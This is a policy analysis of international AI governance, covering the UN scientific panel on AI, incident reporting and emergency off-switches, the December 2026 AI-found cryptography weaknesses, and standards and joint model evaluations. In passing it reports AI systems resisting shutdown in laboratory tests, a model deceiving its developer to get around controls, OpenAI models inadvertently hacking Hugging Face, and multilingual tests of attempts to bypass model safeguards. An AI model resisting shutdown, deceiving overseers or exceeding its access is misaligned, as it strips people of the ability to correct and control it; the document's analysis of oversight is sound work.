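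The method is similar to the Panel's, in that experts summarise existing research and leave policy to governments. More than 100 experts contributed to the 2026 edition, and about 30 governments and international organisations nominated an advisory panel. The main difference is who decides what goes in. DSIT explained in the interim edition that the report's chair had ultimate responsibility for the text, whereas the UN's Panel publishes what its 40 members broadly agree on. A chair can settle a dispute more quickly, but readers have to trust that person's judgement more.

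The two also differ in scope. The International AI Safety Report covers what general-purpose AI can do, what could go wrong and how developers might prevent it. The Panel covers these topics and also the economy, education, culture, human rights and children.

The two assessments overlap considerably, and Bengio also chairs the older report. Critics could fairly ask why the same scientists should spend their time on both. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI says that other assessments are limited by region, subject or lack of continuity, and that it is the only standing UN body with a mandate for regular scientific assessment of AI. Unlike the older report, it has members appointed by the General Assembly, which also receives its findings.

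Duplication could also give governments more confidence when two groups reach the same conclusion, but only if the groups are independent. The Panel cites the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report for several of its central claims, so agreement between the two adds less confidence than it seems to. Dividing the work would probably make better use of the experts. The Safety Report could cover safety in technical detail, while the Panel drew on it and concentrated on subjects it leaves out.

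### Can an annual report keep up?

The UN AI Advisory Body first proposed a review every six months. Its final report instead recommended an annual report with quarterly digests. The General Assembly kept the annual report but made the shorter papers optional.

One way to compare these intervals is to ask how much AI changes between reports. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cites a study by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, which measures the length of software tasks that AI agents can complete. Length here means the time a human expert would need. It has been doubling every four to seven months. If it doubles every *d* months, it grows over *T* months by a factor of 2^(*T*/*d*):

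| Time between reports | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months (interim report) | 1.8 times | 2.8 times |
| 12 months (the Panel) | 3.3 times | 8 times |
| 6 years (IPCC) | about 1,250 times | about 260,000 times |

Nobody knows whether the trend will last as long as the last row assumes, but the row shows why the IPCC's timetable would not work for AI. A six-year cycle ending in July 2026 would have begun in July 2020, more than two years before the release of ChatGPT.

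Even the yearly cycle of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is slow. The figures in its first report run to May 2026, and the next report is due in May 2027, according to the Panel's *Preliminary Report* page. A minister who consulted the first report in April 2027 would be reading figures 11 months old. The problem was already visible at the launch, where a journalist pointed out that the US government had withdrawn Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5 models and restored access only the night before.

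More frequent reports would solve only part of this. Researchers can run a new model through test questions within days, so a six-monthly update on abilities would contain plenty of new results. Effects on society take longer to measure. Bengio noted at the launch that studies of AI and jobs take a year or two, by which time the models have changed. A body that reported on jobs every six months would mostly repeat the same studies. Updating different subjects at different speeds would make more sense, and the Panel could do this through its thematic briefs. The International AI Safety Report already works partly this way, with two shorter updates published in late 2025 between its full editions.

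### Information that companies keep

Much of the best evidence about frontier models is held by the companies that build them, whereas climate scientists can measure the atmosphere themselves. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI found that developers largely design their own safety tests, and that government experts mainly see the results that developers choose to share. Developers also set their own thresholds for when a model is too dangerous to release, and no outside body verifies them.

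The Panel has no right to demand any of this information, because its task is to summarise existing research. The UN AI Advisory Body had hoped that a UN panel would be a "safe harbour" where researchers from different companies and countries could exchange ideas, but a company with a valuable secret has little reason to take part. The Council on Foreign Relations counted four members whose main jobs are at large American technology firms. These members know the industry but may not be free to share what they know, and they bring the kind of conflict of interest that governments wanted to keep out.

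A better option is for governments to require developers to open their models to outside evaluators, much as regulators require evidence from drug and aircraft makers. The Panel could then summarise what the evaluators publish and would not need its own access. At the launch, Ressa named access for independent measurement first among the things that would help close the gaps in the evidence. Such a requirement would move the difficulty to national law, where it probably belongs, but the countries that matter most are the few where frontier developers are based, and one of them voted against the Panel.

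### Pressure from governments and donors

The Panel's separation from governments protects its text better than the IPCC's procedure does. No delegate can strike out a sentence, and the members have promised, as UN experts, not to take instructions from any government. Governments and others can still apply pressure in less direct ways.

The UN General Assembly told the Secretary-General to support the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI within existing resources and invited voluntary contributions, which must be made public. The Panel thanks Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund for support without which it could not have done its work. There is no sign that these donors influenced the findings, but the Panel depends on so few of them that it would be in trouble if one objected to a report and stopped contributing.

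The UN's own agencies could also influence the Panel. They compete for money and mandates on AI, and the Council on Foreign Relations reports that governments therefore wanted the Panel's support staff to come from across the UN, not only from the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. That office coordinates the secretariat, although staff from several other agencies contributed to the report. As a safeguard, the people who help with drafting answer to the Panel's members on content.

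Governments can also change the Panel's terms, which the General Assembly may reconsider at its eighty-second session, beginning in September 2027. By then the Panel will have published only its preliminary report and, if it keeps to schedule, one annual report. Its members might be tempted to avoid offending governments before that review. Publishing the Panel's rules of procedure, as Britain requested, would make it easier for outsiders to notice such caution.

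### Acting before the evidence is clear

Even a perfectly independent and well-informed panel would face the "evidence dilemma", a term the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI uses, following the International AI Safety Report. Governments need evidence to make good decisions about AI, but it may be too late to act by the time they have it.

A simple calculation shows when it makes sense to wait for scientific evidence. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new kind of model is dangerous. If it is, it will eventually cause harm worth 200 units unless the government introduces a safeguard, which costs 10 units and prevents the harm completely. Scientists need a year to find out for certain whether the model is dangerous. Let *q* be the chance that the harm occurs during that year.

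- Acting now costs 10.
- Waiting costs, on average, 200*q* + 10(0.10 − *q*). The first part is the harm that arrives before the scientists finish. The second is the cost of the safeguard if the danger turns out to be real but has not yet struck.

If *q* is 2%, the average loss from waiting is 4.8, and waiting is the better choice. If *q* is 6%, the average loss is 12.4, and the government should act at once. The break-even point is just under 5%. The total chance of danger is 10% in both cases, but they differ in how soon the harm would come. Faster progress can therefore justify earlier action even when scientists are no more certain that a danger exists.

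The calculation assumes that the safeguard works, which favors early action. The Panel found little evidence on whether existing governance instruments are effective, so a government that acts early might take on the burden of a rule that prevents nothing. Ressa acknowledged at the launch that policy fails both when it waits for evidence and when it acts without it.

In the United Nations transcript, Bengio advised looking for decisions that make sense in several possible futures. AI progress might soon plateau, continue on its current course, or speed up sharply as AI systems take over more of the research. He said he did not know which will happen. Training government staff to test models would be useful in all three cases, while an expensive ban might be justified in only one.

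Horizon scanning can also ease the dilemma. If somebody notices a danger a year earlier, scientists can start studying it that much sooner and may finish before it has had much chance to cause harm. Scanning will sometimes prompt studies of dangers that turn out not to exist, but a wasted study usually does far less damage than a mistaken law.

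## Risk monitoring, incident reporting and emergency response

The UN AI Advisory Body's interim report combined three tasks in its sixth function. Risk monitoring means watching indicators of known dangers before anything goes wrong, whereas horizon scanning means looking for new ones. Incident reporting means telling others what went wrong so that they can avoid it. Emergency response means acting while the harm is still spreading.

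In July 2026, OpenAI models inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Someone monitoring risks might have tracked how well models break into computers in tests, and how many of those models had internet access. An incident report would explain what OpenAI's models did and which security flaws they used, so that other developers could check their own systems. In an emergency response, OpenAI would stop the models, Hugging Face would close the breach, and somebody would warn other possible targets. OpenAI admitted in August that it could have reacted sooner.

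No proposal specifies all the details, but each task would plausibly need something like this:

| Task | Information | From | To | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk monitoring | Test results, and which services depend on which models | Developers, cloud companies and large users | A supervisor who can compare companies | Monthly or quarterly |
| Incident reporting | What happened, which system, who suffered, and the suspected cause | Developers and operators, but also users and journalists | A national authority, then an international body | Hours for the worst cases, weeks for the rest |
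| Emergency response | Where the harm is now, and what to patch or switch off | Whoever controls the affected systems | Governments and companies that can act | Minutes to hours |

### Watching the whole sector

For risk monitoring, the interim report suggested a "techno-prudential" model, by analogy with macro-prudential supervision in finance. Before the 2008 financial crisis, supervisors mostly checked whether each bank could survive on its own. But many banks held similar mortgage investments, so they lost money together, and when one sold its investments, the price fell for the others. Macro-prudential supervisors therefore watch the financial system as a whole. In a lending boom, for instance, they can make all banks build up extra capital, which the banks may use in a downturn.

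The same problem arises in AI when many organisations depend on one model. Suppose ten hospitals each use an AI system with a 1% chance of failing badly in a given month. If they use ten different systems that fail independently, the chance that all ten fail in the same month is one in 10²⁰. If they all use the same system, the chance is 1%. An inspector who assessed each hospital separately would find a 1% risk at each in both cases.

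*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) applies the idea to AI developers by proposing an early-warning system for the models that companies use internally, which are often more capable than those they have released. The system would measure each model's safety buffer, combine the results across companies, and watch for ways trouble at one company could spread to another.

A techno-prudential system would be difficult to build because there is no agreed unit for the safety of a model, whereas banks measure their buffers in money. Financial supervisors also have a legal right to see a bank's books, but that right belongs to national authorities, and the international committees mainly agree on standards. A techno-prudential system would probably have to begin in the same way, with national supervisors pooling their figures. They could start by asking banks, hospitals and ministries which models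 they use, since dependence is easier to measure than safety.

### Notification in health and nuclear law

The usual model for incident reporting is the International Health Regulations, with their 24-hour deadline for notifying WHO. The procedure has several steps:

1. Local health workers report an unusual event. If it is urgent, the national authority has 48 hours to assess it.
2. Officials ask four questions. Is the effect on public health serious? Is the event unusual or unexpected? Is there a significant risk that it will spread to other countries? Is there a significant risk of restrictions on travel or trade? If at least two answers are yes, the 24 hours begin. For a few diseases, including smallpox and SARS, a single case is enough.
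3. If WHO hears of an event from someone else and asks about it, the government has 24 hours to give a first reply.
4. WHO's Director-General consults a committee of experts and decides whether to declare an international emergency.
5. The Director-General recommends measures to other countries. The recommendations are not binding and expire after three months unless WHO renews them.

The four questions would need little rewording for AI. The declaration is a weaker part of the model, because experts can disagree when evidence is scarce. The committee on COVID-19 was divided when it met on 22 and 23 January 2020, and WHO declared an emergency only on 30 January. A week's delay matters in an epidemic and could matter more with AI, because attackers can exploit a software flaw around the world in hours.

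Nuclear law is simpler. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, the Soviet government said nothing in public until 28 April, by which time workers at a Swedish power plant had detected the radiation. Within five months governments had adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. A country that has an accident must notify the International Atomic Energy Agency and any countries that may be affected "forthwith", though the convention sets no fixed number of hours. The country first gives the time, place and nature of the accident, and then details such as the weather and the amount of radioactive material released. The duty applies only if the release may cross a border and affect safety in another country. Reporting accidents with nuclear weapons is optional.

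Nuclear accidents are hard to keep secret because neighbouring countries can detect the radiation. There is no comparable signal when someone steals a model's weights (its learned parameters) or when a model discovers a dangerous technique inside a company's data centre. A notification treaty for AI would therefore depend much more on honest reports, whistleblowers and inspections.

### Reporting in 2026

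No treaty yet requires governments to report AI incidents to an international body. The nearest thing to a global system is run by the OECD. It defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm, and an AI hazard as an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. Its AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor uses software to find both in the news, and started with a feed of about 150,000 English-language articles a day. In 2025 the OECD also published a common reporting framework that governments can choose whether to use, a form with 29 items, seven of them mandatory.

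The volunteer-run AI Incident Database relies on people to submit cases and on editors to check them. It recorded 233 incidents in 2024, 56% more than the year before.

Both collections depend heavily on what journalists and the public notice, so they can miss failures inside companies and harm in places with little press coverage. A rise in the count may also partly reflect greater interest in AI. The counts are therefore a poor measure of how often AI causes harm, but the individual cases are still useful to developers and regulators.

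Legal reporting duties can cover incidents that never make the news. The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, which the EU has moved to delay, give companies 15 days to report a serious incident, 10 if someone has died, and 2 if it seriously disrupts critical infrastructure. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models report to the European Commission's AI Office. The EU's code of practice gives them 2 days to report serious and irreversible disruption of infrastructure and 5 days to report serious cybersecurity breaches, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). California's SB 53 gives developers of frontier models 15 days to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office, and 24 hours to alert an authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

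These reports go to regulators in Europe or California, and neither law obliges the regulator to share them with the rest of the world. A health ministry in Kenya could use the same model as a hospital in Germany and learn of a serious failure only from the newspapers.

### Incidents that the rules miss

Deadlines are useful only if the rules cover the right events. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) checked this by applying their own eight-criterion framework to ten incidents. The framework sorts incidents by whether they call for international coordination, an alert, or no international response. They also compared it with the EU AI Act and SB 53, and found four common weaknesses.

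The most important gap is that both laws mostly require reports only after harm has occurred. Under SB 53, a developer whose model weights are stolen has to report the theft only if it leads to actual harm, such as death or injury, but the developer is unlikely to find out what the thieves do with the model. Gomez and colleagues found one clear exception in SB 53, which covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls. They recommend a short list of events that companies would always have to report, just as countries must always report smallpox under the health regulations. The list would include theft of weights, loss of control over a model, and a model's help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

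The laws also assess incidents one at a time. At its peak, the chatbot Grok produced about 6,700 non-consensual deepfake images an hour. Any one of them might count as a moderate harm, but together they were severe. EU rules for banks and other financial firms already deal with this problem by requiring a firm to add up computer failures that share a cause.

Another weakness is that the thresholds are either vague or very high. The EU law refers to infringements of fundamental rights, which a developer can't easily detect in its data. SB 53 uses figures such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, so a breach that harmed 10,000 people less severely could fall below them.

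Some harms have no clear beginning or end. OpenAI has estimated that about 500,000 ChatGPT users a week show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. If the presence of any such users triggered an alarm, it would never switch off. Gomez and colleagues suggest setting a normal level and raising the alarm when the number deviates unusually from it, much as banks monitor fraud losses.

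Gomez and colleagues' own framework may also miss incidents that matter to other countries. Of the ten incidents, it sent five to international coordination and two to an alert, and discarded three. One of the discarded incidents was an alleged plot to use the poison ricin, which police in other countries might well have wanted to know about. Gomez and colleagues also chose the incidents themselves, so the exercise shows how the rules can fail but not how often.

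### Off-switches

In an emergency, someone must be able to act as well as share information. The interim report called for an emergency response capacity that countries would maintain jointly, including "off-switches", but did not explain how these would work.

The mechanics of shutting down a model are fairly simple if it runs only on its developer's servers. The developer blocks customers' access and stops every copy, including those run by its own staff and cloud partners. It needs staff on duty at all hours and a way to confirm that no copy is still running. It also has to prevent the model from interfering with the shutdown, since some systems have resisted shutdown in laboratory tests.

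A model that anyone can download has no central off switch. Governments could ask websites to remove it and cloud companies to stop running it, but they couldn't recall the copies on private computers. Cutting the power to a data centre would stop the copies there, along with other customers' unrelated services.

Switching off a widely used model can itself cause an emergency. Hospitals, banks and emergency services that depend on it need a substitute or a manual procedure they have practised. A techno-prudential supervisor could help by keeping a list of who depends on which model.

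Deciding who may use the switch is much harder. If any government could shut down any model, one might do so to hurt a rival's economy. If all governments had to agree, the model would keep running while they argued. National governments already have some of this power, as the United States showed in 2026 when it withdrew two of Anthropic's models and later restored them. Customers in other countries had no say in either decision. A realistic first step would be to require governments to notify each other before a shutdown, or immediately afterward if there is no time, and to hold regular drills.

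### The cryptography discoveries of December 2026

An off-switch would not have helped in the most important recent case, because the danger came from what researchers had learned. While testing unreleased models, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said they had promptly told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They did not name the algorithms and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

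Much of the sequence is nevertheless public:

- October and November: Anthropic found a flaw in elliptic-curve cryptography, a common way of protecting data online, and OpenAI later reproduced most of the result. These dates come from AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic and OpenAI findings on elliptic curve encryption alarm NSA* (2026), a summary of a New York Times report that relied on unnamed sources.
- 2 December: The National Security Agency (NSA) and two other US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting cryptography in use. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that the NSA also urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to resist quantum computers. Eight technology companies endorsed the government's guidance the same day, in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition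 to post-quantum cryptography* (2026).
- 3 December: Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed that the discovery was new and valid. It had learned of it from its US partner through classified channels, according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*.
- 5 December: The two companies confirmed their role, which the Financial Times had reported two days earlier, as Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*, notes.

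At least one other company knew more than the public did. The security researcher Soghoian (2026) recounts in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that the chief executive of Cloudflare, which handles a large share of web traffic, said his company had received a briefing. The other companies that endorsed the guidance did so within a day, so they presumably had some warning too. It is not public when Britain learned of the discovery, and nobody has said that the American government told other countries or any international body before 2 December. *The US encryption push unnerves Europe’s cybersecurity apparatus* (Clark and Roussi, 2026) reports that European officials and researchers fear having to rely on US intelligence agencies to judge whether their own systems are secure.

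Most existing rules would not have required anyone to notify an international body of the discovery, even if they had applied worldwide. The EU AI Act and SB 53 mostly require reports only once harm has occurred, and none had, which made the discovery a hazard in the OECD's terms. The nuclear convention applies only if a release has occurred or is likely. Gomez and colleagues' list of events for immediate escalation does not include such a discovery, so their framework might at most have produced an alert. But a rule modelled on the four health questions would have covered it, because the discovery was serious, unexpected and relevant to every country that uses the internet.

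Under such a rule, the US government would have had to notify the body within a day of its own assessment. If the reported dates are right, other governments might have heard one to two months earlier than they did. That would have been a modest gain, because replacing cryptography takes years. Britain's cyber agency kept its existing timetable, which calls for the most important systems to switch by the end of 2030.

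A larger benefit would have been independent advice to governments, which an international group of cryptographers with access to the findings could have given. The Korea Herald's *US agency says recent discoveries by AI firms pose 'significant threat'* (2026) reports that the three agencies' joint statement on 2 December said there was no "immediate and widespread threat", while the NSA also spoke of a "significant threat" to encryption. Both can be true if the danger is serious but years away. Other governments couldn't check this, however, and they have reason to be cautious, because the NSA breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American ones. Soghoian points out that outsiders can't tell whether the agency already knew of the weaknesses.

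### How much to tell, and to whom

The main risk of notifying more governments is a leak. If each government independently had a 1% chance (an invented figure) of leaking the details before defenders were ready, the chance of at least one leak among *n* governments would be 1 − 0.99ⁿ, or about 5% for 5 governments, 26% for 30, and 85% for 190. A government might also keep the details to itself and use them to read other countries' messages, including encrypted traffic it recorded years earlier.

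However, the danger depends on what the notice contains. An international body could tell every government that a weakness exists and which systems to replace first, share technical details with a few vetted experts, and give the method to nobody. The nuclear convention is a partial precedent because it lets a country mark information as confidential.

Naming the vulnerable algorithm, even in a brief notice, tells attackers where to look. In this case, though, outsiders soon began to work out which algorithm it was. Soghoian describes how Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, studied the NSA's guidance and inferred that the discovery might be an attack on 256-bit elliptic curves. Keeping the algorithm secret therefore hindered attackers only slightly, while people who run ordinary systems had to guess what to replace. Soghoian worries that panic will lead to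 rushed upgrades, which cost more and can take important systems offline.

A duty to disclose that the weakness existed and how to protect against it would thus probably have done some good, though requiring disclosure of the method would have been reckless. Either duty would have needed American cooperation. Soghoian cites a Reuters report that the NSA has shut down the companies' cryptography research and proposed that further work require security clearances and give the agency a "first look" at the findings. The agency is therefore unlikely to give them to the UN within a day. Voluntary sharing at the UN's policy dialogue would not have helped, since the first meeting had closed in July.

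Companies publish some findings of this kind voluntarily. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* describes attacks that an earlier model found on HAWK, a newer digital signature scheme, and on a reduced version of the common cipher AES. Neither attack affected a system in use. An international duty to report would matter for the more dangerous findings, which companies and governments have the strongest reasons to withhold.

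### Why people might not report

Governments may not report incidents because doing so can hurt their economies. In November 2021 South Africa promptly reported the Omicron variant of COVID-19, and within days many countries had restricted travel from southern Africa. A company that reports an AI incident could similarly lose customers or have its model suspended, while competitors with the same flaw stay silent. Penalties for concealment would help only if someone is likely to discover it. An international body should therefore also accept reports from employees, users and researchers, as WHO does with unofficial reports of disease. Governments could also promise not to suspend a model merely because its developer reported a problem quickly.

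Companies also worry that victims will use their reports in court. The EU's code of practice states that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. International aviation rules go further and separate accident investigations from the question of blame. A similar rule for AI could keep the report out of court while leaving victims free to sue on other evidence. Full immunity would go too far, because a careless company could escape liability by reporting its own negligence first.

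Too many reports can also be a problem. Suppose an international body receives 10,000 reports a year, of which 10 concern real emergencies. Its staff recognise 9 of the 10 but also raise the alarm over 1% of the other reports, which is about 100. Only about one alarm in twelve is then real, even though the staff are right about 99% of the reports. Governments would probably soon stop paying attention to the alarms.

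Stricter screening would reduce false alarms, but staff would also miss more real emergencies. It would be better to begin with steps that cause little disruption if the alarm is false. Staff could first call the developer and send a confidential notice to national contact points, leaving a public declaration or a shutdown until someone had confirmed the danger. A hundred unnecessary phone calls a year would disrupt little, whereas that many shutdowns could do more harm than the emergencies.

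## Technical standards and compatible rules

An office that collects incident reports from many countries can compare them only if those countries test and describe AI systems in similar ways. Governments can achieve this by several methods, which discussions of AI governance often treat as the same. To see the differences, suppose a company makes software that screens retinal photographs for diabetic eye disease and wants to sell it in the European Union, the United States and Australia.

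### One diagnostic tool in three markets

A technical standard is an agreed way of making, measuring or describing something, and companies can ignore it unless a law or contract requires them to follow it. For the eye software, a standard might specify how to calculate sensitivity, the share of patients with the disease whom the software flags. Suppose the company tests the software on 100 such patients, and it flags 85, misses 5 and cannot read the photographs of the other 10. Without a standard, the company could honestly report a sensitivity of 94% (85/90) by leaving out the patients with unreadable photographs, or 85% by counting them as misses.

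A legal norm is a rule that a state enforces. Before a company can sell certain medical software, the EU requires a certificate from an approved assessor, the US Food and Drug Administration must authorise the product, and Australia requires an entry in a national register. Laws can also give voluntary standards some force. In the EU, a company that follows an officially listed standard is legally presumed to meet the matching requirement. World Trade Organization rules require governments to base their technical regulations on international standards unless those standards would be ineffective or inappropriate.

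Under mutual recognition, governments accept each other's tests, inspections or approvals while keeping their own rules. Recognition can also go one way. Australia's regulator accepts EU certificates and FDA authorisations as evidence, but the FDA does not accept an Australian approval in place of its own. Recognition can lapse, too. In May 2021 the EU stopped recognising Swiss certificates for medical devices because the two sides had not updated their agreement, and Swiss manufacturers had to appoint representatives inside the EU.

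Interoperability means that different rules or technical systems work together without being identical. On the technical side, the eye software has to read pictures from many cameras and send results to many hospitals' record systems. On the legal side, Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States share a programme in which a single audit of a manufacturer's quality controls serves all five, though each regulator still makes its own decision about the product. The company could use one audit for two of its three markets, but would need another for the EU.

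### Who votes on a standard

Two of the main standards bodies, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), are non-governmental. Their members are national standards organisations, one for each country, and they run a joint committee on AI. A standard goes through these steps:

1. A member proposes it. Work begins if two-thirds of the participating members who vote are in favour and at least five promise to send experts.
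2. The experts write a draft and look for consensus, which in ISO's sense means that nobody keeps up serious opposition on an important point.
3. National members vote on the draft over 12 weeks. It passes if two-thirds of the participating members' votes are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against.
4. If the draft still needs technical changes, members hold a final vote lasting eight weeks.

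The process usually takes about three years. Companies have no vote, but they employ many of the experts who write the drafts.

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is a UN agency, so governments make the final decisions. It has 194 member states and more than 1,000 other members, including companies and universities. Once a study group considers a mostly technical text ready, members get four weeks to comment, and if nobody raises a substantial problem, the text can take effect within about two months. A text with consequences for regulation takes closer to nine months. Neither figure includes drafting time. For a regulatory text, governments have at least three months to respond, and 70% of those that reply must agree to let the study group decide. The study group can then approve the text only if no government at the meeting objects.

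### The standards exchange

The UN AI Advisory Body counted 3 AI standards from ITU, ISO/IEC and the engineers' association IEEE in 2018, and 117 by mid-2024. It found that these bodies had no common language and no agreed definitions of terms such as "fairness", "safety" and "transparency", so two products could both meet a standard for transparency and have little in common.

The Advisory Body recommended an AI standards exchange that would keep a register of standards, identify gaps, and debate and evaluate the standards and how they are made. The exchange would not write standards itself. The debate would probably add the most, because ISO, IEC and ITU have little reason to criticise their own work, and the Advisory Body wanted civil society and members of a scientific panel to take part.

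The standards bodies have now built all or most of the register. ISO, IEC and ITU proposed a database in October 2024, and ITU presented it in July 2025. It now covers more than 870 standards and related publications, including drafts, according to ITU's *AI Standards Exchange Database*. This figure is not comparable with the earlier 117, which covered only adopted standards from fewer bodies. Users can search by industry, by application and by the human activity that an AI system automates.

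ITU's *AI Standards for Global Impact* explains that the database links to the documents but does not store them, and that readers have to buy some of them. The fields listed for each entry include the title, committee and status, but not the document's definitions. A health ministry could use the database to find every standard on medical AI, but would have to read them all to learn whether they define "accuracy" the same way. ITU also planned a committee of contributing standards bodies to oversee the database. Such a committee can keep the entries current, but it is a poor substitute for outside evaluation.

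### Ten members and three joint tests

A standard for testing AI is of little use if two competent laboratories follow it and get different results. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until late 2025, has studied this problem most directly. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States; China is not a member. Britain coordinates the network in 2026, according to *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI).

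The network has published three joint tests, which were meant to compare methods more than to judge the models. In the pilot, which the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) describes, American, British and Singaporean teams tested the same model, Llama 3.1, on the same public benchmarks. These were the results on school mathematics and on reading comprehension:

| Institute | Mathematics (% correct) | Reading (score out of 100) |
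|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9, later corrected to 96.2 | 77.5 |
| United Kingdom | 94.8 | 73.3 |
| United States | 96.4 | 82.7 |

The gap in mathematics came from the software around the model. The teams shared their code and found differences in how much text the model could write and how a program extracted the final answer. If a model runs out of space before it states its answer, for instance, the program marks it wrong even when the reasoning was sound. The benchmark has 1,319 test problems, so Singapore's correction equals about 83 of them.

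The reading scores differed because the American team deliberately told the model to reason step by step and spent extra time improving its instructions, while the other teams kept theirs basic. None of the three scores is wrong. The American score is closer to what the model can do with skilled prompting, and the British score is closer to what a casual user would get.

In February 2025 the network tested two openly available models in ten languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports how the models responded to requests touching on crime, privacy and intellectual property, and to attempts to bypass their safeguards. The network's members produced more than 6,000 translated prompts. Another AI model graded the answers, and then people fluent in each language checked the grades.

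Human graders judged the models' answers acceptable 85% and 74% of the time on average, and every language came within about 10 to 15% of English. English was usually ahead, though it did worse than other languages on privacy. The automated grader was less dependable. It disagreed with the human graders on 18.9% of the Japanese answers, 15% of the Telugu and 10.6% of the Mandarin, most often because an answer opened with a warning and then gave harmful help. In Japanese, this disagreement was larger than the gap between languages being measured, so a laboratory that relied on the automated grader alone could easily have reported a difference that did not exist or missed a real one. The human grades also have weaknesses, since most languages had few annotators and the results come from a single run.

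In July 2025 members tested AI agents, in nine languages, on about 1,500 tasks involving fraud and leaks of sensitive information. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports that the better model behaved safely in at most about 57% of cases in any language. The best results for one model on one type of risk were about 60 to 70%, compared with about 99% in the earlier exercise on conversation. The two exercises used different models and topics, so the gap is only weak evidence that agents are harder to make safe. The two automated graders disagreed with people on about 23% and 28% of cases. In a separate strand on hacking skills, the models ran into faults in the test environment on 13 to 40% of the tasks they failed. Those faults may have caused some of the failures, so the results may understate how dangerous the models are.

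The network drew on this work for its first guide to good practice, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It advises evaluators to score answers the same way every time, but to let prompts vary between models when the aim is to measure each model's best performance, and to record every change. Such a record would have explained the pilot's reading scores from the start. The guide leaves out agents, attempts to break safeguards, and how to interpret results, so it covers the easier part of the problem. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists agents as the next topic.

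The joint tests seem to have stopped. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) found no published exercise after July 2025, and the United States did not take part in that one. It also found that the institutes leading each exercise ran the models and built the analysis tools. Kenya wrote new tasks on fraud and phishing for the agent exercise, but nothing in the published record shows it running a model in any of the three exercises. Canada, a much richer country, was in a similar position, so money alone does not explain the division of work. The records do not show whether either country wanted a larger role.

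### What a common body would save

Incompatible rules make companies prove the same thing repeatedly. Suppose, with invented figures, that a full set of tests for the eye software costs $300,000. If three countries each required different tests, the company would spend $900,000. If all three accepted one set of tests and charged $30,000 each to review it, the total would be $390,000. A large manufacturer would barely notice the difference, but a small one might give up on two of the markets, leaving patients there without the software.

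Conflicting tests can also make the law arbitrary. If Singapore, Britain and the United States had allowed only models that scored at least 92% in mathematics, Singapore would have banned Llama 3.1 and the other two would have allowed it, solely because of a setting in the test software.

Mutual recognition could solve part of this without a common body, but each pair of countries would need its own agreement. For *n* countries, that is *n*(*n* − 1)/2 agreements, or 45 for the network's ten members and nearly 18,000 for 190 countries. With a common standard, each country has to adopt only one text.

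This is a good argument for common standards, but ISO, IEC and ITU already write them, and three institutes sorted out the mathematics scores with some shared code. The main thing missing is a place where laboratories from rival countries can compare methods. ISO and IEC have both Chinese and American members but do not run joint tests of models. The network has run such tests, but without China. WAICO also aims to harmonise standards, which could help or produce a competing set.

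A common body should also leave some duplication in place. The institutes discovered Singapore's error because three of them had run the same test. If Britain and the United States had recognised Singapore's result instead of running the test themselves, the wrong figure would have stood. For important models, it would be sensible to agree on one method and have at least two laboratories apply it independently.

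### Who does the drafting

Critics of standard setting worry that industry dominates it. Committees meet for years, and a company that expects to profit from the result will pay for its engineers to attend, while a patients' group usually can't afford to send anyone. National voting gives some protection, but delegates vote on a text that somebody else wrote, and few of them can rewrite a technical draft in 12 weeks.

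Governments compete for the same influence. The Chinese newspaper 南方都市报 (Southern Metropolis Daily) reports in *我国牵头制定78项人工智能国际标准，涉及数据治理、人机交互等关键领域* (2026) that China is leading work on 78 international AI standards. In the institutes' network, the American member will "continue to advocate for U.S. interests", according to NIST (2026), the US standards agency it belongs to.

It would be better to pay for other people to take part than to exclude companies, which know how the systems work and have to apply the standards. The UN Chief Executives Board for Coordination found that involving the main affected groups from the start, and having them help pilot a framework, makes adoption more likely. For joint tests, Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant get direct access to the models and lead at least one strand. Both remedies cost money, and neither gives a small delegation the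 staff of a large company.

### Standards that arrive too early or too late

Another objection is that the science is too young. A committee that standardises a test now may oblige companies to keep running it after it stops being informative. The mathematics benchmark in the pilot was already close to that point, as the institutes acknowledged when they chose it. At the rates METR measured, the length of tasks AI agents can complete would grow by a factor of between 35 and 512 in the three years an ISO standard usually takes to develop.

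Waiting also has drawbacks. European standards bodies missed a 2025 deadline for the standards that support the EU AI Act, and the European Commission cited the delay when it proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems.

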